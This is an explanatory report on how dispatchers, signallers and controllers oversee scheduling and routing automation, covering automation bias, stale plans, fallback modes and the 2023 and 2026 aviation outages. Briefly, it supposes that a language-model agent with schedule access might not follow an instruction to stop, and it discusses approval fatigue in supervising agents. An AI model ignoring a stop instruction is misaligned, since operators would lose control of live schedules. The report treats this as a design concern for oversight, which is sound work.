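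Looking at alternatives did not stop pilots from accepting the poor route in the San Antonio case. Nine of the ten with an automatic suggestion worked out routes on more than one side of the weather, compared with five of the ten sketchers. Several found the better western route, rejected it because of moderate turbulence near the end, and went back to the program's route without asking how reliable the forecast was there. One of them later said he preferred the western route. So a dispatcher needs to judge both plans by the same criteria, not just look at an alternative. The software could help by listing the same risks for each plan.

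Taking the suggestions away caused other errors. In the second case, pilots could pass north or south of a storm, and the winds favoured the north. Of the 20 pilots with access to suggestions, 19 went north. Four of the ten sketchers went south, which used about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer. Three sketchers never opened the wind map. In the San Antonio case, one sketcher flew around the eastern side of the weather and used 24% more fuel than the western route.

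Whether people think before or after seeing a suggestion seems to matter, but giving them the option to think first may not be enough. Pilots who could ask for a suggestion could form their own view beforehand, yet in the first case exactly as many of them took the program's route as in the group that received suggestions automatically. An operations centre that wants an independent judgement probably has to ask for it before displaying the plan.

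*Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems* (Smith, McCoy and Layton, 1997) combined the pilots' results with those of 27 airline dispatchers and found that a suggestion shown early in a person's own evaluation can affect how they assess the situation and compare the alternatives. The pilots' unfamiliarity with the job therefore does not fully explain the effect.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews evidence that people agree with an AI system more often if they see its answer before forming their own. It also describes "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying attention to what they approve because an agent repeatedly asks for permission. Experienced programmers who supervise coding agents take shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct because it has passed its tests. The paper does not study dispatchers, but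 a dispatcher might similarly assume that a plan is good because it has passed the independent checker, which tests only the written rules.

### Signallers who act before the software does

British rail signallers have worked beside automation for decades, and most never click "accept". *Impact of automation*, by Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, compares three levels of automation. At the lowest, the signaller is responsible for every train's movements; at the middle level, trains follow predefined paths; and at the highest, software sets the routes from the timetable. Automatic Route Setting (ARS), in use since the late 1980s, belongs to the highest level and also decides which train goes first when some are running late.

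ARS does not show which route it will set next. A signaller who expects a bad decision has to act first, by setting a route by hand or switching ARS off for one stretch of track. Signallers do this often, but they rarely turn the whole system off except in extreme disruption.

Observers watched experienced signallers at four centres for 90 minutes each, recorded what they did, and asked them how far they trusted ARS. The signallers behaved very differently even when conditions at their workstations were similar. Those who intervened more differed from those who intervened less on some aspects of trust, most strongly on whether they understood the system. Laboratory studies usually find that reliability matters most. One likely reason for the difference is that a safety-critical system which has run for years is already reliable, so signallers have less to disagree about when it comes to its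 reliability. The observations cannot show whether poor understanding leads people to intervene or something else explains both.

Some signallers sat forward with a hand on the trackball, waiting for the right moment to intervene, while others leaned back but still followed the trains. A log of clicks would record the same inactivity for both. It would also miss disagreements that a signaller settled by acting before the automation did. Similarly, an airline dispatcher who expects the planner to keep a flight could cancel it by hand, and the log would show a manual change but no refusal.

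### What Lufthansa's 222,714 accepted changes count

Davies and colleagues report that, between January 2022 and January 2025, controllers at SWISS accepted 222,714 changes proposed by the software. These made up 26% of all the changes the controllers made, which implies about 857,000 changes in total, roughly 634,000 of them made by hand.

The 26% is the software's share of the changes made, not an acceptance rate, which is the share of the software's proposals that people accepted. The 26% is consistent with controllers accepting 97% of 230,000 proposed changes or 22% of a million.

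Almost all of these changes must have come from the Schedule Optimizer, which can reassign aircraft and crews but cannot delay or cancel a flight. Since it could not do much of a controller's work, the low share does not mean that controllers distrusted the software.

Accepted changes also far outnumber decisions. SWISS published the optimiser's results as its official plan 6,797 times in the period, with an average of about 33 accepted changes per plan. A controller who accepted a whole plan with one click would therefore have added about 33 to the total. Controllers sometimes edited a plan before using it, which suggests that at least some approvals involved real judgement.

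The airline used the optimiser on 1,038 days, and the accepted changes affected about a quarter of its flights, which is good evidence of routine use. But acceptance counts cannot show whether people accepted the right plans. In this invented example, two dispatchers each review 100 plans, five of which are faulty.

| | Dispatcher A | Dispatcher B |
|---|---|---|
| Sound plans accepted | 95 of 95 | 90 of 95 |
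| Faulty plans accepted | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Acceptance rate | 95% | 95% |

Dispatcher A caught every fault. Dispatcher B caught none and refused five good plans. Let f be the share of plans that are faulty, d the share of faulty plans that the dispatcher refuses, and r the share of sound plans that the dispatcher refuses. Then

acceptance rate = (1 − f)(1 − r) + f(1 − d).

Nobody can work out the three unknowns on the right from the acceptance rate alone. To estimate them, someone has to review a random sample of plans once the facts are known and decide which were faulty. The sample must include accepted plans, because reviewing only refusals would miss every faulty plan the dispatcher accepted.

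Acceptance is a poor measure of trust too. A dispatcher may accept a plan they distrust because there is no time to make another, or refuse a plan from software they trust because the hangar has just called. Recording how long the plan was open helps a little. A dispatcher who accepts 100 changes after 20 seconds cannot have read them all, although a longer time does not prove that they did.

### When overriding the planner helps

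Apart from Lufthansa's single comparison between its solver and a controller, there is little direct evidence on whether human overrides improve or worsen airline schedules. The route experiments offer some guidance, because human judgement helped on some problems and hurt on others.

People did better than the program when they knew something it didn't account for. In the San Antonio case, they knew that summer storms in Texas can grow quickly and that forecasts can be wrong. They did worse when they had to search many routes or combine data the program already had, as with the winds in the second case. A dispatcher therefore has a better reason to override a plan if they can name a fact the program left out than if they think they can find a cheaper arrangement of the same flights.

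Some disagreements are about preferences. In the fourth case, a northern route around an isolated storm saved about 2% of the fuel and three minutes, but the storm was slowly moving that way. Seventeen pilots went north, ten went south, and three kept to the original route. Layton and colleagues conclude that there is no objective way to say who was right. At an airline, this pattern would mean the plan depended on who was on shift, and managers would have to decide how much extra fuel the added safety margin was worth.

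Judging overrides one at a time can be misleading. Suppose a dispatcher thinks there is a 30% chance that an aircraft will leave the hangar late, which would add €60,000 to the cost of the plan. Using another aircraft costs €10,000 and avoids the risk. Over ten such cases, the dispatcher would spend €100,000 and save about €180,000, because about three of the aircraft would have been late. Overriding is therefore worthwhile, but in the other seven cases the aircraft would have been ready on time and the override will look like a waste. If managers criticise those overrides, dispatchers will learn to stop making them.

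Recording a brief reason for each override, such as "hangar says late" or "hotel cost too low", is useful because someone can correct the data or the objective if the same reason keeps appearing. Gaube and colleagues call this "systemic" oversight, to distinguish it from "real-time" oversight of single outputs. The independent checker should also retest the schedule after every override, because a sensible change to one flight can leave another without a legal crew.

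### Four ways to divide the work

Operations centres can ask the dispatcher to do more than approve a finished plan. The times below are for a hypothetical repair with ten changes, assuming the planner takes two minutes to find a plan and the dispatcher takes two minutes to read each change.

| Arrangement | Time in the example | Typical error | How the error shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| The planner recommends one plan | 22 minutes | The dispatcher accepts a poor plan after judging the alternatives more harshly | Reviews of accepted plans find faults. Dispatchers say later that they preferred something else. |
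| The planner offers three options | 25 minutes, including three to compare the options before reading one in full | All the options share a wrong input, or a better one is missing | Dispatchers keep building plans that were not on the list. |
| The dispatcher drafts first and the planner criticises | About an hour for a full draft, or 23 minutes for notes on the main choices and a reading of the planner's version | The draft is inefficient because the dispatcher overlooked data or could not search widely enough | The planner finds a much cheaper plan that obeys the same rules. |
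| The dispatcher approves goals and limits | Several hours in advance, then about five minutes to deal with exceptions | The limits leave something out, and the planner repeats the mistake many times | Similar complaints arrive from several places, or small delays add up. |

Recommending one plan is quick and makes full use of the planner's search, but it most closely resembles the automatic suggestion in the route experiments. It suits small repairs with reliable data, where a poor plan would do little harm.

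Layton and colleagues suggest that the program show the best route on each side of a storm, so that the pilot has to look at the data to choose between them. They also warn that people may fixate on the routes offered and miss a better one. In a schedule repair, the options should differ in ways that matter, such as cancelling Hamburg, cancelling Prague or calling in a standby crew. Three plans that cancel the same flight and differ by a few minutes do not give the dispatcher much of a choice. Reading all three options would take much longer than the time allowed in the table. If they share half their changes, the dispatcher has 20 changes to read, which takes 40 minutes.

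Drafting first lets dispatchers form their own judgement before they see the software's plan, but it is too slow for a large repair. The pilots had roughly 20 minutes for each single-flight case. A shorter version may keep much of the benefit. While the planner searches, the dispatcher spends three minutes noting which flights to protect, which to give up first and which records look doubtful. The screen then shows where the plan conflicts with the notes. This is an inference from the route experiments, so an operations centre should test it on past disruptions before relying on it. Dispatchers can also become attached to their own drafts, so the planner's criticism of a draft should include the cost difference and the facts behind it.

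Approving goals and limits is the only one of the four that can keep up with very many changes. ARS already works much like this, with the timetable as its goal and the signaller stepping in when necessary. Smith, Billings and colleagues draw a similar contrast in US air traffic between management by permission and management by exception in *Alternative Architectures for Distributed Cooperative Problem-Solving in the National Airspace System* (1999).

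An airline might let the planner delay any flight by up to 30 minutes and swap aircraft of the same type, but require a person to approve every cancellation and any change to the last flight of the day. If 36 of the 40 changes in the earlier example fall within those limits, the dispatcher has four left to read. That takes eight of the ten available minutes, so approving them can be a real decision. The limits also have to cover totals, because a planner that delays 36 flights by 30 minutes each stays within its limit on every flight but adds 18 hours of delay.

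A language-model agent would need the same kind of limits, with separate software to enforce them. Asking the dispatcher to approve each step would probably cause the approval fatigue that Mitchell and colleagues describe. Grouping the routine steps under one set of limits would leave the dispatcher with fewer requests, each worth attention.

### Who decides when SMART makes a recommendation?

Human control is hard to judge from the outside, as it is with SMART, the AI-supported tool that the FAA extended nationwide on 10 November 2026. SMART's recommendations go from a team of specialists near Washington to the FAA's command centre, and then to local facilities. In *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system* (Ortutay and Funk, 2026), Phillip Buckendorf, chief executive of Air Space Intelligence (ASI), which designed SMART, said of the human operators: "They make the decision, they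 are the decider, they are the judge."

House Democrats doubted that the staff were ready for that role. On 13 October they asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to examine the software. They wrote that frontline safety staff apparently had "little to no input" into its development and had received limited training and information during deployment. They also warned that the AI might invent safety-critical information or interfere with experienced controllers' decisions.

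Ortutay and Funk report no direct reply from the FAA on staff involvement or training. Officials and ASI have answered the broader concern by stressing that SMART assists people and does not run flight control. That describes who has the authority, but the lawmakers were also asking whether those people know enough to exercise it. Their complaint is serious if the signallers' experience carries over, because understanding the automation was the aspect of trust most closely tied to how signallers used it. The letter is still an allegation from members of one party, and the word "apparently" suggests they were not certain of the facts.

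SMART's recommendations pass through three groups of people before they reach the aircraft, and how well this protects against bad ones depends on whether each group checks independently. If each group independently catches half of the bad recommendations, one in eight gets through. But if the command centre and the local facilities assume that the specialists near Washington have already checked everything, half get through. The number of approvals would be much the same in both cases.

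The FAA says an initial test in the Washington area helped reroute 180 flights and saved an average of ten minutes and 80 gallons of fuel per flight. These figures cover flights that changed route, so they suggest that useful recommendations reached people who could act on them. To judge the human part of the system, an auditor would also need to know how many recommendations each group received, how many it changed or refused and why, and how the refused ones would have turned out.

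Some of the public debate has been about whether SMART caused the nationwide ground stop that began three days after the expansion. Officials and ASI said it did not, and Vasile (2026), in *Mullin*, reports that the FAA blamed a faulty or badly installed router. But a recommendation tool can work without any technical fault and still lead people to approve poor routes, as the program did in the San Antonio case.

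## Recognising that the planner has lost the operation, and switching to a simpler mode

Refusing a bad plan helps only if the planner can produce a better one in time. In a large disruption, changes can arrive faster than the planner and the staff can deal with them, so that every plan is out of date before anyone uses it. The operations centre has to notice this early and switch to a simpler fallback mode that it has defined in advance.

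### How a plan goes stale

A plan starts to go out of date when the planner reads its data. The planner then has to compute the plan, the dispatcher has to review it, and someone has to tell the crews and gate staff. These steps make up the planning cycle.

Suppose three events happen every minute, such as delays, sick calls and cancellations, and each touches a random 0.5% of crew assignments. The share of assignments still untouched after t minutes is

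(1 − 0.005)^(3t).

About 74% of assignments (0.995^60) are still untouched after a 20-minute cycle, and about 41% after 60 minutes. To issue a plan with 90% of assignments untouched, the centre would have to finish the whole cycle in seven minutes.

Many repairs depend on several assignments at once. A swap involving three crews works only if all three assignments are still correct. Each has a 74% chance of still being correct after 20 minutes, so the chance that all three are is 0.74³, or about 41%.

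The formula is a rough guide to how fast a plan ages. It assumes events are random, but a storm hits the same crews repeatedly, so more of the network stays unaffected than the formula suggests. The damaged part, however, is usually the one the plan was meant to repair. Some affected assignments also still work, for example when a crew with two hours to spare arrives ten minutes late.

It also assumes that the cycle has a fixed length, when stale plans make the cycle longer. Suppose a plan changes 200 assignments and takes ten minutes to compute, review and send, and each stale assignment adds half a minute while staff find a substitute. With n events a minute, the cycle length T satisfies

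T = 10 + 0.5 × 200 × (1 − 0.995^(nT)).

| Events per minute | Cycle settles at about | Assignments untouched by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 minutes | 91% |
| 2 | 49 minutes | 61% |
| 3 | 80 minutes | 30% |

Tripling the number of events makes the cycle four times as long. The 20-minute cycle in the first example could not have lasted. A real breakdown can be worse, because repairs made from stale plans strand more crews, which causes new events.

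David Woods, who studies how people and automation cope with emergencies, uses the medical term "decompensation" for this kind of collapse. A body can make up for a weakening heart for a long time, so the patient seems stable until the reserves run out. An autopilot can hold an aircraft level while ice builds up on a wing, then return control to the pilots when the aircraft is almost out of control. In an operations centre, staff can keep cancellations low by working harder while the backlog grows. Managers who watch only cancellations and delays will get the warning late, so they also need to measure how hard staff are working to keep those numbers down.

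### Warning measures and their thresholds

The thresholds below are for an invented airline. Each operator would need to replace them with values from its own records.

| Measure | How to count it | Starting threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Age of data | Time since someone last confirmed the records that the plan depends on | 21 minutes at one event a minute, 7 minutes at three |
| Crews with unknown location | Share of crew members on duty whose recorded position is missing or contradicted | 2% |
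| Unresolved assignments | Flights in the next 12 hours without a complete legal crew | Staff will not clear the list before the flights are due |
| Rework | Share of a plan's changes that staff alter before using them | Twice the level on an ordinary busy day |
| Telephone waiting time | Longest current wait for a crew member calling in | The same limit as for the age of data |

The limits on data age come from the stale-plan formula and keep 90% of assignments untouched. They also determine the limit on waiting time, because if a pilot waits 40 minutes to report being in the wrong city, the planner's record of that pilot has been wrong for at least 40 minutes.

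A 2% limit on missing crew members is less strict than it may seem. A flight with a crew of six needs all of them, so if 2% of people are missing at random, about 11% of flights lack at least one. The figure is lower if crews travel together, because the missing people are then concentrated on fewer flights.

The trend in unresolved assignments matters more than the total. Suppose that at 18:00 the list for tomorrow morning has 90 entries, staff clear 40 an hour, and 55 new entries arrive every hour. The list will reach 270 by 06:00, even though staff could clear the original 90 in a little over two hours. If the airline cancels enough flights to cut the arrivals to 25 an hour, staff will clear the list by midnight.

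An airline can test a threshold by replaying past disruptions. Suppose it replays 100 that its planner handled and five that it did not. A threshold that gives two hours' warning in four of the five failures, and a false alarm in six of the other 100, is probably good enough for triggering a minor precaution but not for cancelling half the timetable. Milder modes should therefore have lower thresholds. The centre should leave a mode only when conditions have stayed better than the entry threshold, by a set margin, for an hour or two. Otherwise it will keep switching back and forth.

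### What a planner's odd cancellations can reveal

Another warning sign is an odd cancellation from Lufthansa's disruption solver, which can cancel every flight if it has to. Suppose one aircraft's record shows it in maintenance until 15:00 and also operating a flight at 14:00. If the solver could not cancel that flight, it might report that no feasible plan exists for any of the airline's 300 remaining flights. Instead, it cancels the one flight and plans the other 299, and the odd cancellation points the dispatcher to the faulty record.

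A sudden rise in cancellations that nobody can explain by weather or crew shortages suggests that the data have become unreliable. The dispatcher should check the record behind each such cancellation before publishing it. According to the pilots' union, Southwest cancelled flights in December 2022 that its records listed as having no crew, although most of them had pilots.

### Keeping the planner itself running

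The planner's computers can also fall behind, since a large disruption produces more requests and harder ones. Davies and colleagues explain how hard requests can bring down a shared solving service. One hard problem uses up a server's memory, the operating system stops the server, and everyone using it loses their answers. When their programs retry, the hard problem goes to another server and stops that one too.

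Retrying without a limit lets hard requests accumulate. Suppose 100 new requests arrive each minute, one of them is hard, and every hard request fails and returns a minute later. After about 100 minutes, half of each minute's requests are hard.

Google's service, which Lufthansa's planner depends on, runs each problem in a separate process with its own memory limit, so a hard problem can't stop the others. When demand exceeds capacity, the service sheds load by ending some running jobs to make room for others. Which jobs it ends depends on how many other jobs the same user has running, how long the job has run, and whether a person is waiting for the answer or the job can be done later.

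An operations centre can prioritise its own requests in the same order. Repairs to the next few hours of the schedule come first, re-planning for later days can wait, and experiments should stop. Dispatchers also need a limit on retries, because running the planner again on the same bad record uses capacity and probably returns the same useless answer.

### Five fallback modes

The mildest mode freezes part of the schedule. For example, the planner may no longer change flights that leave within two hours or that stay clear of the affected hub. This protects crews who already have their instructions and reduces the number of messages staff have to send. However, the airline misses some improvements, and delays within the frozen part carry over from one flight to the next. Lufthansa's aircraft solver includes a quick calculation that would suit this mode. It keeps each aircraft's sequence of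 flights and gives each flight the earliest departure that the ground time allows. The solver uses the result only as a starting point for a better search, but the calculation itself needs little data and moves no flight to another aircraft. The independent checker would still have to test whether the crews stay within their duty limits.

Planning each region separately protects quiet regions from trouble elsewhere and gives each team a smaller problem. Plans still go out of date just as quickly, because if an airline divides its network into four equal regions, each gets a quarter of the events, but each event touches 2% of the region's assignments instead of 0.5% of the network's. The gain comes from shortening the planning cycle. With three events a minute across the network, cutting the cycle from 20 minutes to eight raises the share of assignments that no event has touched from 74% to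 89%. However, a region can no longer easily borrow another's spare crews, and someone has to manage every flight that crosses a boundary. An airline whose crews cross the country in a single sequence, as Southwest's did, would gain much less.

Plans prepared in advance avoid most of the computing. An airline could keep one for a hub closed until noon, one for a hub at half capacity and one for the loss of its crew-tracking system. Staff can spend days checking these plans, and can even use mathematical proofs that would take too long during a live repair. The centre then does not have to invent a plan during a crisis. But none of the plans will fit the day exactly, and every new timetable makes them out of date.

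A reduced timetable frees crews and aircraft to act as buffers and produces fewer events. The US government imposed one in November 2025, when too few air traffic controllers were at work during a government shutdown. According to Flightradar24's *US orders airlines to cancel 10% of flights*, the order covered 40 airports and required cuts to rise from 4% to 10% over seven days. Fortune (2025) reports that airlines concentrated the cuts on smaller regional routes with several flights a day, and that United and American said they had quickly rebooked most travellers.

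Passengers bear most of the harm from cancelled flights, and that harm rises sharply once the spare seats run out. An airline can carry everyone on the same day only if the share of flights it cancels is no larger than the share of seats that are empty. If flights are 90% full, for example, it can cancel at most 10% of them. In practice the limit is lower, because many empty seats are on the wrong routes.

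Stopping and resetting is the most severe mode. The airline halts most or all of its flights, finds its crews and aircraft, and rebuilds the schedule from their actual positions, much as Southwest did after Christmas 2022. The airline loses a day or more of flying but protects the rest of the week.

The table gives the remaining conditions for each mode. The people named are suggestions, and smaller operators will have fewer levels.

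| Mode | Data it needs | Who may order it | How normal working resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze part of the schedule | Current times and crews for the frozen flights | Any senior dispatcher | The frozen period expires, unless someone renews it |
| Plan each region separately | Accurate records within each region, and a list of flights that cross boundaries | Duty manager | Regions merge in pairs once their records agree |
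| Use a prepared plan | Positions of crews and aircraft, and a list of flights that have already left | Duty manager | The planner takes over at a set hour, usually overnight |
| Run a reduced timetable | Crews and aircraft available each day, and bookings | Head of operations control | The airline restores flights in steps while the warning measures stay low |
| Stop and reset | A fresh count of every crew and aircraft, made without relying on the old records | Chief operating officer or a named deputy on shift; air traffic authorities can impose a stop | The first flights use only confirmed crews and aircraft, and the rest follow in waves |

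The FAA ended its 2025 order in steps. It lowered the flight cuts to 3% after what it called a "rapid decline" in staffing triggers, the alerts it used to judge controller shortages. Three days later, on 17 November, it lifted the cuts completely.

Before the normal planner resumes control, it can run for a few hours without publishing its plans, while staff compare them with what crews and aircraft are doing. If it still assigns people who are elsewhere, its data are not yet accurate enough for it to take over.

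### Who may order the switch

Every shift needs someone with the authority to order a switch to each mode, because a threshold is of little use if nobody on duty can act on it. The airline should agree in advance that this person will not have to justify a false alarm that met the threshold. Otherwise each manager has a reason to wait for more evidence. Southwest could see by Friday that its aircraft and crew plans did not match, but it did not decide to cut its schedule until Monday.

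One remedy is to start the mildest mode, a freeze, automatically if a warning measure stays above its threshold for 15 minutes and nobody decides otherwise. An unnecessary freeze does little harm. A person must decide to start the more severe modes, because software reading bad data might otherwise cancel a workable day.

Clear authority allowed FAA officials to halt departures at all US airports on 13 November 2026, after communication problems affected several control centres and while technicians were still looking for the cause. *Nationwide Ground Stop*, the agency's later account, describes the stop as a precaution. An airline can likewise stop a planner whose results it can no longer trust, without first finding out what went wrong.

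If a language-model agent can change the live schedule, switching to a simpler mode has to include removing its permission to do so. An instruction to stop rebooking crews might fail, but separate software that rejects the agent's changes would not depend on the agent following that instruction. This is an inference rather than a tested result.

### Cancel early or wait?

Every mode beyond a freeze will probably involve cancelling flights that might have flown. Suppose cancelling a flight in the morning costs €40,000, because passengers can still change their plans, and cancelling it just before departure costs €100,000. If p is the chance that the flight will be unable to leave, waiting costs p × €100,000 on average, so cancelling early is cheaper when p is above 40%.

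That calculation covers only the one flight. A late cancellation that also breaks the crew's next two flights might cost €250,000 in total, which would make early cancellation worthwhile above 16%. The case for cancelling early therefore gets stronger as the centre becomes less able to repair knock-on damage.

Waiting for a better forecast can have a lower expected cost than either cancelling now or waiting until departure. Suppose p is 50%, and at 16:00 the airline will know for certain whether the flight can leave. Cancelling then would cost €55,000. The expected costs are €40,000 for cancelling now, €27,500 for deciding at 16:00 and €50,000 or more for waiting until departure. But deciding at 16:00 works only if staff can process the cancellation then. If 200 other cancellations arrive at the same moment, many will become late cancellations.

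Passengers also have more options when they learn of a problem early. Lufthansa's airlines used to rebook people after they reached the hub. Davies and colleagues say the new system rebooks them as soon as it is clear that their journey will fail, so some can travel through a different hub and avoid a night in a hotel.

Winter Storm Fern, in January 2026, offers some evidence for cancelling flights early. Travel Agent Central's *Airlines Scramble to Reboot after Winter Storm Fern Freeze* reports that airlines cancelled flights ahead of the storm to keep passengers from getting stuck at airports, and that American added 6,200 seats to move people before and after it. Airlines cancelled more than 11,000 flights on the Sunday. The cancellation rate was 13.76% on Monday and only 0.10% on Tuesday, according to Airways, which took the Tuesday figure from the analytics company Cirium.

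This is encouraging, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Tuesday's figure counted only the cancellations airlines had made by Monday, and such figures can rise overnight. The evidence also lacks a comparison with airlines that waited. Early cancellation can also fail, as it did for Southwest in 2022, when the airline cut flights ahead of a storm that turned out worse than forecast.

### The ground stop of 13 November 2026

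The FAA's trouble began at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time on Friday. EconoTimes' *United Resolves Outage Delaying Departures as U.S. Carriers Rebuild Schedules* (2026) reports that 17 of the FAA's 22 en route centres became unstable. Incoming data produced about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, which overwhelmed old equipment and disrupted radio and radar. Aero Crew News' *FAA Chief Details How Arkansas Router Installation Triggered Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026) reports that FAA administrator Bryan Bedford later told a House committee that a faulty fibre-optic line and a forced router installation had together caused the trouble.

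Departures resumed at 8:15 p.m., less than five hours after the trouble began, but cancellations went on for days. Published totals for Friday alone range from about 5,000, in ABC News' *FAA ground stop live updates* (2026), to more than 12,000. Lin (2026), in *'Walkie-talkie and paper just doesn't cut it anymore'*, uses counts from the tracking service FlightAware, while Airways' *U.S. Flight Disruption Continues After FAA Lifts Ground Stop* uses Cirium's.

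| Count | Friday's total | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Running total in ABC News | Nearly 5,000 | Cancellations up to about 8 p.m., just before the stop ended |
| FlightAware, in Lin | 9,201 | Cancelled flights within, into or out of the US |
| Cirium, in Airways | 9,266 | Departures from US airports that airlines had cancelled or that had not left within three hours of their planned time |
| FAA, in EconoTimes | 12,462 | 9,082 cancellations by major airlines and 3,380 others |

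The FlightAware and Cirium totals are close, but they count different flights. Cirium's includes flights that eventually left more than three hours late and omits flights arriving from abroad. FlightAware's does the reverse, so the two differences may roughly cancel out. The FAA's higher total presumably includes smaller operators that the others miss. The FAA cautioned that it could not link every cancellation directly to the stop, and Cirium's count may include flights that weather would have stopped anyway.

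Saturday's count depends even more on when it was taken. At 10:30 p.m. on Friday, Cirium listed 1,201 of Saturday's flights as cancelled or not flown. By 8:30 the next morning it listed 3,262, and FlightAware's total for all of Saturday was 6,698. For Sunday, *FAA Ground Stop* (Cartwright, 2026) reported more than 1,400 in the morning, and Lin reported at least 1,956 by the evening.

FlightAware's figures are the best guide to the recovery because they cover all three days in the same way. They total about 17,850 cancellations, nearly half of them on Saturday and Sunday, when the FAA was no longer holding any aircraft on the ground.

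Officials had expected schedules to recover fully by the end of Sunday (Associated Press, *FAA says air travel is safe as airlines clear backlog*, 2026). On Monday morning the disruption was still causing cancellations, most of all at Dallas-Fort Worth (Marocco, Muzinga and Castillo, *DFW Airport leads nation in cancellations as Friday's ground stop fallout continues*, 2026). The same day, United halted its flights for 90 minutes after a separate technical fault (Kellman and Bargfeld, *Outage math at the airport*, 2026). A restart plan therefore needs to keep some crews and aircraft in reserve, because a second fault can occur before the airline has recovered from the first.

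### Why the restart took so long

The transport secretary, Sean Duffy, said on Friday night that departures would depend on whether pilots and flight attendants were available, and that some aircraft would have to move on Saturday morning instead. For example, a crew that reported for work at 11:00 with a 12-hour limit has to finish by 23:00. If the flight leaves at 21:00, after the stop ends, the crew can operate it only if it takes less than two hours. A longer flight needs another crew, and there may be none in the city at that hour.

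Javier Vidal, whose company Moonware sells software for ground operations, told Lin that aircraft also had to get back to the right cities. He said ground workers often get their tasks based on scheduled arrival times, and that in a big disruption they may not know which jobs on an aircraft others have already done. Vidal has an interest in making existing methods look bad, but his explanation fits the delays on the ground that passengers described.

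An earlier nationwide halt to departures had much milder consequences. In January 2023, the FAA stopped departures because of a damaged database file. More than 10,000 flights were late, but Air Freight News reported that operations were mostly normal the next morning. American expected fewer than 20 cancellations, and Delta and Southwest said they saw no lasting effects.

The time of day probably explains much of the difference. In 2023, most aircraft and crews were still where the overnight plan had put them, and the airlines had the rest of the day to run delayed flights. In 2026, the stop began when aircraft and crews were partway through their sequences and ended when many crews had little duty time left. The 2026 stop also seems to have lasted longer, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of timing from that of duration.

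An airline that restarts in the evening may therefore do better to cancel some of that night's flights and use the remaining crew hours to position aircraft for the morning. Lufthansa's approach of repairing first and optimising overnight suits this situation. At night most aircraft are parked or on fairly predictable long flights, so a plan goes out of date more slowly.

### Do some airlines recover faster?

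The totals for November 2026 do not show which airlines recovered fastest. Other disruptions provide some evidence, and Southwest's record is the most informative because it varies so much.

On 27 December 2022, the first day of Southwest's reset, United, Delta, American and JetBlue each cancelled no more than 2% of their flights, according to Fortune (2022). Two weeks later, Southwest was again hit hardest in the January 2023 FAA outage, but it reported that it was back to normal the next day. About 46% of its scheduled flights had been delayed by late morning, compared with about a third at American and Delta and 29% at United (Air Freight News, *Southwest Airlines hit hardest after FAA outage, adding to woes*). On the Monday after Fern's peak, Southwest had cancelled 0.37% of its flights, compared with 14% at United, 15% at Delta, 22% at American and 53% at JetBlue.

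So severe disruption on the first day does not by itself lead to a slow recovery. The record fits the idea that recovery depends mostly on whether the airline still knows where its crews are. Southwest lost track of its crews in December 2022, and a morning of delays in January 2023 probably did not damage its crew records in the same way.

Geography is a rival explanation, especially for Fern. That Monday, airlines had cancelled about 66% of flights at Boston and 53% at New York's JFK, two airports where JetBlue concentrates its flying. Southwest may have had fewer flights in the worst-hit places, and it had also changed its crew software since 2022. A fair comparison would follow airlines through the same disruption at the same airports and record how many crews each had lost track of when flying resumed.

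## Sizing and keeping the capacity to recover by hand

When an airline switches its planner off, people have to find a crew and an aircraft for each disrupted flight. The timetable the airline can still run depends on its manual-recovery capacity, the number of schedule repairs people can make correctly per hour without the planner. One of the few public figures for this kind of work comes from British air traffic control, where staff had to take over a job from software in August 2023.

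### The British failure of August 2023

The software that failed converted airlines' flight plans into a format usable by the control systems of NATS, the company that runs most British air traffic control. It did no planning itself. At 08:32 on 28 August, a busy bank holiday, it received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris.

The *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), commissioned by the Civil Aviation Authority, traces the fault to two waypoints that shared the code DVL. The software searched for the point where the flight would leave UK airspace and chose the DVL at Deauville in France. But the DVL in the airline's original plan was Devil's Lake in North Dakota, so the aircraft seemed to leave UK airspace long before it entered. The software could not resolve this and shut itself down to avoid sending bad data to controllers.

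A backup on separate hardware with its own power supply took over. It could cope with a broken computer, but it ran the same software on the same flight plan, so the same programming mistake shut it down too. The whole sequence took about 20 seconds.

That left staff to enter plans by hand. The Swanwick control centre had only seven terminals for this, because staff normally used them just to correct the few plans that the software rejected. The Prestwick centre also had terminals, but its staff weren't trained to enter full plans. The CAA panel says the software typically handled 700 to 800 plans an hour in busy periods and about 900 at peak, while staff could enter about 60 an hour. If all seven terminals were in constant use, each plan took about seven minutes to enter.

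With 750 plans arriving each hour and staff entering 60, the number waiting after four hours is

4 × (750 − 60) = 2,760.

Clearing the backlog of 2,760 flight plans by hand would take another 46 hours, even if no more arrived. Once engineers had restored the software, it processed four hours of plans in about nine minutes, according to the preliminary report by NATS (2023). The backlog is a count of plans rather than aircraft. NATS had forecast 7,536 flights for the whole day, an average of 314 an hour, so the 750 plans an hour presumably include many revisions to earlier plans.

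NATS had some spare time because its main flight data system stores the next four hours of flight data. But the stored data go out of date as flights change their routes, heights and times. NATS told the panel that it would need to restrict traffic after about two hours however much data it stored, because staff could not keep up with the changes. NATS found in its final report on the failure that some staff did not know this and expected restrictions only towards the end of the four hours.

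From 11:00, NATS limited traffic to 360 flights an hour, about 75% of expected demand. It cut the limit to 60 at 12:30 and to 30 at 13:00. The last limit was lower than the rate of manual entry because staff had to give priority to flights already in the air. NATS could hold back departures only from Europe and neighbouring regions, so long-haul flights from elsewhere kept arriving. Airlines also have unavoidable work, since an aircraft in flight still needs a gate and its crew a hotel or another flight.

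Staff exempted 365 flights from the limits when they judged it safe, and 5,592 flights operated that day. The analysis found no safety incidents caused by the failure. But the failure affected more than 700,000 people, and the CAA panel put the total cost at roughly £75 million to £100 million.

### Had manual capacity changed by September 2026?

On 8 September 2026 the fault was in the flight data system itself, which, among other jobs, allocates the codes that let controllers match an aircraft on radar to its flight plan. Airways Magazine's *NATS Traces September 8 UK Air Traffic Failure to Millisecond Software Defect* reports that a valid manual request for a code set off the failure. A higher-priority message arrived during the one millisecond when the system was updating a value. The system paused the request, did not resume it correctly, and produced corrupted data. NATS (2026) blames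 an old software defect that nobody had known about.

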